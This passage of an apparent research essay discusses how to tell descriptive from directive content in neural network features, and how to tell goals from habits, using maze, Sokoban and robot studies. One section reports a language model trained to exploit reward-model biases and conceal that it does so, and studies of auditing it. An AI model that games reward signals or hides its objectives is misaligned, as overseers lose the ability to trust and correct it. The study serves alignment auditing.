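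For Ward, a state is a directive representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, for example, may lead to grasping with different fingers or along different paths, depending on the object and the position of the hand. Attributing the content "grasp" to this state helps explain why the monkey succeeds in all these conditions. The state doesn't have to actually produce different behaviours, as long as it would if the conditions changed. Its contribution must also be specific to the outcome. The cerebellum's control of balance contributes to throwing a ball, but also to most other movements, so it doesn't represent throwing.

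This almost reverses the test. "Turn right" produces the same movement every time, so Ward would probably call it a trigger. "The food is to the east" carries no information about which way the animal turns, but it determines where the animal ends up. If we count the destination as the act, the signal carries 2 bits of information about the act, and the animal gets there by whichever turn its heading requires. Ward says much the same of the honeybee's dance, which sends other bees to a location by whatever flight the wind requires. A researcher could therefore classify the same signal as purely descriptive by counting turns, or as at least partly directive by counting destinations.

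Ward responds to the conflict with Lewis, Huttegger and Zollman by saying that they ask a different question. They assume that a signal has content and ask which kind, while Ward asks whether a directive state has content at all. That seems right, and it means that the two measurements can help sort features into kinds of representation only after someone has shown that the features are representations.

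Ward's condition rules out many features. For example, a late feature whose decoder direction directly raises the logit of "hair" in the same way in every text is probably a trigger. The "rabbit" features that Lindsey and colleagues activated at the end of a line come closer to meeting the condition, because the model reached the word through different sentences in different poems.

We still have to decide when two behaviours are different. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these count as two ways of moving blood, the heart qualifies after all. Ward suggests either letting the purpose of the explanation decide or counting behaviours as different only if the system that uses the representation treats them differently. Ward admits that both options have problems, but the second at least gives us something to measure in a network. Two changes to the stream could count as one behaviour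 if they lead to the same later features.

*On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* argues that modeling what it is to give a directive requires norms that evolve together with the meanings of the signals. A network's layers have no obvious counterpart to such norms, so if this requirement also applies to internal signals, no feature is a directive in the full sense.

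### What a representation needs beyond cause and effect

Harding proposes three criteria, each with its own test, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe that predicts a property on new inputs is enough to show that the activation contains information about that property. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher makes the property harder to read from the activation, leaves other information unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. The change should affect every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, and a single probe can easily point in the wrong direction.

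The requirement that the output get worse in the expected way excludes cases where the output merely changes. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural makes the two verbs equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the output has changed greatly, but the model still has the information that the subject is singular. Much of the evidence from steering would fail this requirement, because it only shows that the output changed.

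A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun also makes the model rate the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports that explanation.

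*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts most of this but makes two objections. One is that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two parts of the city, not just how they make one trip. The paper instead requires a representation to play a causal role in behaviour that responds reliably to the property across a range of tasks. Someone could work out from a map what ink was available at the factory where it was printed, but by this standard the map doesn't represent this fact, because nothing the traveller does depends on it.

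The other objection, about misrepresentation, is that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well as long as they stay on them. So not every failure should be treated as a false representation. This is less of a problem for Harding's intervention, which changes only the representation and not how the system uses it. But if a correction makes no difference, the representation may still have been wrong about something that didn't matter for that input.

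Harding's criteria cover properties of the input, so they are mainly about descriptive content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory Harding uses as an example, gives definitions for both kinds. They rely on the system's *task functions*, which are outcomes that it produces reliably and that evolution, learning or something similar has stabilised. Slightly simplified, they are:

- A state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C helps explain how the system performs its task functions.
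- A state has the descriptive content "C is the case" if C's being the case when the state occurs helps explain this, and the explanation doesn't depend on the state's having produced C.

Shea considers the idea that states caused by inputs are descriptive and states that cause outputs are directive. This often gives the right answer, but Shea rejects it as a definition because whether a state is descriptive or directive depends on which relation explains the system's success. The same objection applies to treating an input-centric label as what a feature describes and an output-centric label as what it directs. The labels list the feature's correlations and effects, only some of which will explain why training kept it.

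Shea also doubts that deliberation can serve as the criterion. In a simple system, processing occurs before and after every state, and it isn't clear which processing would count as deliberate and which as automatic. Huttegger's broad definition avoids this problem by counting all processing as deliberation, but then the criterion measures only how much processing remains.

One of Shea's cases supports the idea that an unclear input label can point to directive content. A brain circuit chooses left or right by the colour of a stimulus or by its motion, depending on the context. The state that drives a leftward choice correlates with a mixed condition such as "mostly red or mostly moving left". Other parts of the circuit track colour, motion and context more closely, so the mixed condition adds nothing to the explanation. The state therefore directs a choice without describing the stimulus.

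Another case is a command to raise the right arm. Before any feedback arrives, other systems use the command to tense muscles in the legs and pelvis so that the body stays balanced. The command directs the arm, but it also describes what the arm will do, because the adjustments help only if the arm goes up. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku look rather similar. They make the line end in "rabbit", while other features rely on that ending to prepare a suitable comparison. If this analogy is right, the features for a planned word also describe how the line will end.

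On Shea's account, producing the next word can't explain a pretrained network's success, because the network never produces the next word of the text it is learning from. It only gives that word a probability. Shea discusses a small neural network that sorts objects into categories, in which an output state means both "this object is of type A" and "put it in box A". By analogy, the content of the "hair" feature would be "the next word is probably 'hair'" and "give 'hair' a high probability". On this reading, the feature directs the prediction, and directing what someone reads takes a further step.

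### Where the mistake is when they disagree

Anscombe's grocery list, where the mistake can be in the list or in the bag, suggests a test that doesn't depend on comparing labels. One can look for cases where a feature doesn't match the world and ask what would have to change for the system to do better. The feature was a false description if changing it to fit the world helps, and an unfulfilled instruction if changing the world or the output to fit the feature helps.

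For the "hair" feature in a pretrained model, the cases might look like this:

| What happens while the feature is active | What improves the prediction | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|
| The text continues with "eyes", and the model had expected "hair" | Turning the feature down | In the feature, so it was false |
| The text continues with "hair", but later features had suppressed the word | Bringing the output into line with the feature | In the output, so the feature was unfulfilled |

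A feature that produced both kinds of case would have both descriptive and directive content. This test is more demanding than checking whether a feature correlates with one thing and causes another, because it depends on which change restores good performance. Harding's correction covers the first row, but the second would need a matching intervention on whatever suppressed the word.

The test needs a standard for what counts as better, and the network's present behaviour can't provide one. Shea imagines two machines that arise by chance. One reliably catches moving objects, and the other reliably lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. If success were whatever a machine does reliably, a catch would be a mistake for the second machine, and if a fault made the first machine behave like the second, it would count as succeeding at a new task. Shea therefore includes the system's history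 in the standard. Training gives a network such a history, with a more explicit objective than evolution has, since developers write down what they are optimising. But Harding notes that current models go through several stages of training with different objectives. If a feature lowers the reward but improves the prediction of ordinary text, the result of the test depends on which stage's objective one uses.

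A single mismatch also proves very little, because the model predicts probabilities. If a feature raises the probability of "hair" to 20%, and "hair" follows in 20% of such texts, the feature isn't wrong in the other 80%. To show that it is wrong, a researcher would need to find a kind of text in which the feature fires just as strongly but "hair" follows less often, for example only 2% of the time. In that kind of text, the feature would make the probability of "hair" too high on average, and turning it down should improve the predictions.

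The comparison is harder to set up when the model writes the text itself, because there is no independent next word to compare the feature with. If the "rabbit" features are active and the line ends in "habit", the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the features forecast the wrong word or the model wrote the wrong one. One could instead insert words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. If the "rabbit" features then fade and another ending takes over, they behaved like a forecast that the network revised. If they stay active and the model finds another way to reach "rabbit", they behaved more like an instruction that the model was still following.

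## What would mark a feature as part of a goal

A system with a goal varies its actions to suit the circumstances. A feature that makes a model write "hair" could be an instruction, but it isn't a goal, because it promotes one word in one way. If later features suppress that word, the feature has no other way to produce it. A list of the outputs a feature promotes therefore may not show that it belongs to a goal.

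*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes two properties behind most formal accounts of goals. Goals control behaviour rationally, so someone who means to run the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the start. By contrast, a desire may not affect behaviour, and a habit may affect it in ways that make no sense. Goals also combine with each other and with knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury lengthens the practice runs gradually, and starts stretching after learning that it helps. The paper doesn't offer these properties as a definition, but they suggest tests that a simple command would fail.

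One such test uses their example of a rat in two situations. In one it wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, and in the other it wants the big piece and a small pink one. Each situation has its own best route. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, while a rat with the combined goal would collect all three. So activating two features together should produce a sensible route to all the targets if the features hold goals, but may produce a blend that suits neither goal if they hold routes or commands.

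### A feature that leaves the next move open

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on an eight-by-eight grid that wraps round, so an agent that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite one. The four possible targets are A (column 2, row 2), B (column 6, row 2), C (column 2, row 6) and D (column 6, row 6), counting rows from the bottom. A feature with four settings selects the target, and a researcher uses each setting equally often. The agent starts on any of the other 60 squares with equal probability and takes a shortest route. It begins with the longer of the horizontal and vertical distances, and picks at random if there is a tie.

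From column 3, row 4, the agent goes down for A, up for C, and right for B or D. From column 4, row 3, it goes left for A. Over all the starting squares, each first move is equally common for every target, because the grid looks the same from each target and in each direction. The information test gives these results:

| What the researcher tries to predict from the feature | Information |
|---|---|
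| First move, without knowing the start | 0 bits |
| First move, knowing the start | about 1.4 bits on average |
| Square where the agent ends | 2 bits |

If a labelling method amplified the feature and averaged the effect over many starting squares, the average probability of each move would stay at 25%, and the feature would appear to promote nothing. If the feature responded to instructions such as "go to B", it would have a clear input label but no clear output label, and a researcher would probably class it as descriptive. To see that the feature determines the agent's destination, the researcher would have to record where the agent ends up.

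The agent could also be following stored routes, one for each pair of start and target. Putting a wall across the usual route would test this, since an agent that aims at the target should go round it.

Even then, the 2 bits wouldn't show that the feature supplies the aim. An agent that always looks for food could have a feature that records which of the four squares has food on it. All three numbers would be the same, but the feature would only hold a fact that the agent uses to pursue its goal.

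### Different forms of the same goal

Goals have a form and a content. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but have similar content, because they favour roughly the same behaviour. Abel and Ho suggest that the second may be easier to plan with, because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

On this view, the content of a goal is a ranking of ways to behave. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the rewards are only the goal's form. A reward of 7 means nothing until one knows which behaviours it favours over others. Likewise, the agent on the grid could have one feature for "A" or three features that rule out B, C and D, and it would end up in the same place despite the different labels.

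Sometimes a small difference in form does change the content. Suppose one adds an extra reward for each move from situation s to situation s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives every situation a score, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A classic result is that extra rewards of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. If γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the target, the agent gains 1 for each step closer and loses 1 for each step away, so walking in a circle adds no reward overall. Without the penalty for stepping away, it could gain 1 every two moves by stepping back and forth. A feature that fired whenever the agent got closer would have the same input label with or without the penalty, although the goals are quite different.

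Some goals can't take the form of a score for each situation at all. For example, an agent might pass through two squares in turn and have to go the same way in both, either left twice or right twice. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two squares, then

[r₁(left) + r₂(left)] + [r₁(right) + r₂(right)] = [r₁(left) + r₂(right)] + [r₁(right) + r₂(left)]

The two acceptable ways of behaving have the same total score as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable ones can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho report a proof that such cases exist in every finite environment when the reward depends only on the latest situation. Searching a network for a feature that scores situations could therefore miss a goal of this kind.

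### A maze network and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a 3.5-million-parameter network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

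Three distances predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. An efficient cheese-seeker would respond only to the number of steps, so the network's pursuit of the cheese seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. The most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location,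 but probably carry something else too.

The researchers then set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored each target square by the average probability of the moves on the direct path to it, using the geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average per-move score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. If a ten-move path scored 0.695, the network would follow it without a detour only about 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰). Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

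The input label for these channels would be "where the cheese is". They would have no useful output label, because the cheese can be in any direction and the channels don't consistently promote any one move. An outcome test is much more informative, because editing the channels sends the network to a chosen area by different moves in different mazes.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for a place

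Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but editing them could have changed either what the network represents as true or what it is trying to reach. Suppose a system scores each place by

V(place) = Σ_o P(o is there) × U(o)

where P is how probable the system takes it to be that object o is there, and U is how much the object is worth to it. P is a belief and U is a desire. Say there is cheese on the left, worth 1, and a ball on the right, worth 0. The left scores 1 and the right scores 0, so the system goes left. If a researcher swaps the believed positions, the right scores 1. If the researcher instead leaves the positions alone and swaps the worths, the right also scores 1. The system turns right in both cases, so the turn doesn't show which of the two the researcher changed.

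In another experiment, Mini and colleagues calculated how the network's activations in a maze differed with and without the cheese, then subtracted this difference while the network ran. The network often behaved as it did when they hid the cheese, though not in every maze. This alone doesn't favour a belief over a desire, because making the cheese worthless would have the same effect. But the same subtraction worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction removed the network's interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. The difference therefore seems to be about a location, although it could still be a desire for that location rather than a belief that the cheese is there.

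They also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner with one that didn't. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, and they suggest that it raises the corner's priority. It might instead represent the existence of an open path. Subtracting it didn't make the network any less likely to go to the corner, which would be surprising if the vector simply measured the strength of the network's goal of getting there.

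A better experiment would make the network treat the same fact in opposite ways. One could train a new network on mazes with a coloured border that shows whether the cheese brings a reward or a penalty. With the cheese at A, the researcher would then edit the activations so that they pointed to B:

| What the edited activation represents | Border for reward | Border for penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that the cheese is at B | Goes to B | Avoids B |
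| A desire to reach B | Goes to B | Still goes to B |

Only the penalty mazes separate the two. A feature for how much the cheese is worth would behave differently from both, because changing it would make the agent avoid the cheese instead of approaching it, wherever the cheese was.

This test can't be used on the original network because cheese was always good during its training. The network may not even have a feature for the worth of cheese. The cheese's location varied from maze to maze, so the network needed activations to keep track of it. But because its worth stayed the same, the preference could be built into the weights that connect the cheese channels to the moves. If so, a search through the features would find the network's belief about where the cheese is but miss its desire for the cheese. The same could happen with any goal that stays constant throughout training.

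Experiments on animals have a similar logic. In Abel and Ho's example, researchers move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. Abel and Ho count this as *reward devaluation*, in which an outcome stops being rewarding, but moving the water changes where the rat should go to drink. Letting the rat drink its fill beforehand changes how much the water is worth to it, without moving the water. A rat that adapts to the move is using a belief about the water, and a rat that stops fetching water after drinking is also responding to a change in desire.

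*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes something close to a devaluation test. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it picked up the key every time. In another set, which had no door, the key was useless and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Whether the model took the key therefore depended largely on whether the key was useful. But in the grids without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make this part of its behaviour more like a habit.

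The results also depend on when researchers probe the model. A probe for the map of the grid fell from about 75% accuracy before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards, while a probe for the next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. Someone who examined only the activations just before the move would find less information about the target and more that looked like a command.

### Routes and targets in Sokoban

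In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible and planning ahead helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a network that plays the game. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as if it were using the time to improve its plan.

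To test whether the plan mattered, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random directions of similar size:

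| Route and directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied a lot from one set to the next, so they are only a rough baseline. But most of the differences are large, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the plan.

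In the successful runs, the edits changed the agent's route but the boxes still ended up on the targets, so these features look like part of a plan rather than part of the goal. The two labels wouldn't reveal this. An input label would be hard to write because the features depend on what the agent will do later, and an output label would be something like "push right from this square". An outcome test shows that the agent fills in the rest of the new route and still finishes the level, so something else in the network must be directing the agent to put the boxes on the targets.

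Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a likely candidate in a separately trained network of the same type. They could read the network's plan from individual channels without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 held routes, eight relayed the next move, and another eight mostly held the locations of targets. The remaining 21 had no clear meaning. The network builds its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes routes that run into obstacles.

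When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to all the other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. They also edited channels to change the agent's next move. This worked at least 98.9% of the time with the next-move channels, 86.3% with the channels for box routes and 53.2% with those for the agent's own route. The last figure is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

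The channels that gave researchers the most control were therefore the ones that most resembled simple commands, so success at steering is an unreliable measure of how close a feature is to a goal. The target channels are closer to a goal, but they seem to describe where the targets are. In Sokoban, boxes always belong on targets, so the network may have no separate feature for the goal of putting them there.

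### Knowing about an objective and pursuing it

The same problem comes up when researchers look for a hidden objective in a language model. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human raters and may have biases that the trained model can exploit. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit such biases and hide that it does so, then had four teams of people try to find out what it had been trained to do. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training procedure. The model is first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewards it for exploiting most of these biases, with a few left out to test whether it exploits those too.

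Lindsey and colleagues, writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how features related to these biases affected the original model's answers. One bias that training had never rewarded was a supposed preference for poems followed by a second poem about the first. Inhibiting the features cut the probability of this second poem from about 48% to 12%. In another example, the model listed some top law schools and then changed the subject. In 42% of 50 samples, it told the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it told them to vote. Inhibiting the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. Training had never rewarded the 9-1-1 advice either.

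The input label "biases of reward models" would leave out that these features are active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases are irrelevant. An output label would depend on the conversation, since the features help to promote an extra poem in one and advice to vote in another. Both answers would supposedly lead to the same outcome, a high score from a biased reward model.

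The model's use of biases it was never rewarded for is fairly good evidence that it was pursuing a goal, because it combined an aim with facts from the documents. But this is evidence about the model as a whole, and the features might supply the aim or only the facts. Inhibiting the features doesn't settle which, because losing the facts could stop the behavior even if the aim remained.

Some of the behaviour looks more like habit. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for things like herbs contributed most to this answer, and they promoted chocolate without involving the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues think training had created a "hardwired" link between recipes and chocolate. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so they contributed too.

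Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and found that their model also exploited biases held back from training. One SAE feature fired both on the documents about the biases and where the model acted on them, for example by recommending films or writing numbers with needless decimals. They take this as a sign that the model had connected the behaviour with what it had read. The feature could be part of a goal of exploiting the biases, or it could simply recognise examples of them, whoever wrote them. In the original Llama it fired mainly on technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning, so a label written before the training would have been little help in predicting either role.

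A version of the coloured-border experiment could help show whether a feature is part of a goal. A researcher would amplify the feature while asking the model to remove from an answer everything that a biased reward model would wrongly favour. If the feature supplies knowledge, the model should find and remove more of the biased material. If it supplies the aim of scoring well with reward models, the model should leave more of that material in or add some.

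It would also help to compare the effect of amplifying the feature at different stages of training. After training on the documents, the model has learned about the biases but hasn't yet had the training that rewards it for exploiting them. If amplifying the feature only made the model talk about biases at that stage, but made it exploit them after the later training, the later training would have connected what the model had learned to its behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their model and data, which should make such tests easier.

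### Task progress in a robot

A measure of progress seems especially close to a goal, because progress has to be towards something. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for one in π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. They defined progress by the share of time remaining in a successful run of length T:

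τ = 1 − t/T

This value is 1 at the start and 0 at the end. A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 95% of its variation (R² = 0.95). But when the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's output barely changed. The output probably depended on the images and not on what the robot was supposed to do.

They then trained a probe on a later layer and added examples with swapped instructions, which they labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² was only 0.33. The labels for the swapped examples were a rough guess, since the researchers had no runs in which the robot carried out the swapped task.

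Pushing the activations along the first probe's direction had no visible effect on progress readings in later layers, and it didn't make the robot act as if it were further along. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is readable but not steerable, but acknowledge that they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength. A probe's direction can also be a poor one to push along, even when the network uses the information the probe reads.

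The input label would be "how much of the run is left", and this experiment gives no output label. The arm's destination is more revealing. In a fruit-picking task, the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, and the robot still reached for the original one in all ten runs. When they kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, the robot grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 runs and otherwise reached for the fruit's old position.

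This is much like moving the water in the rat's maze. The robot mostly went to the old location, so it seems to have memorised where to reach in each scene. The probe may therefore be measuring how far the arm has got through a learned movement, even when that movement doesn't lead to the fruit named in the instruction.
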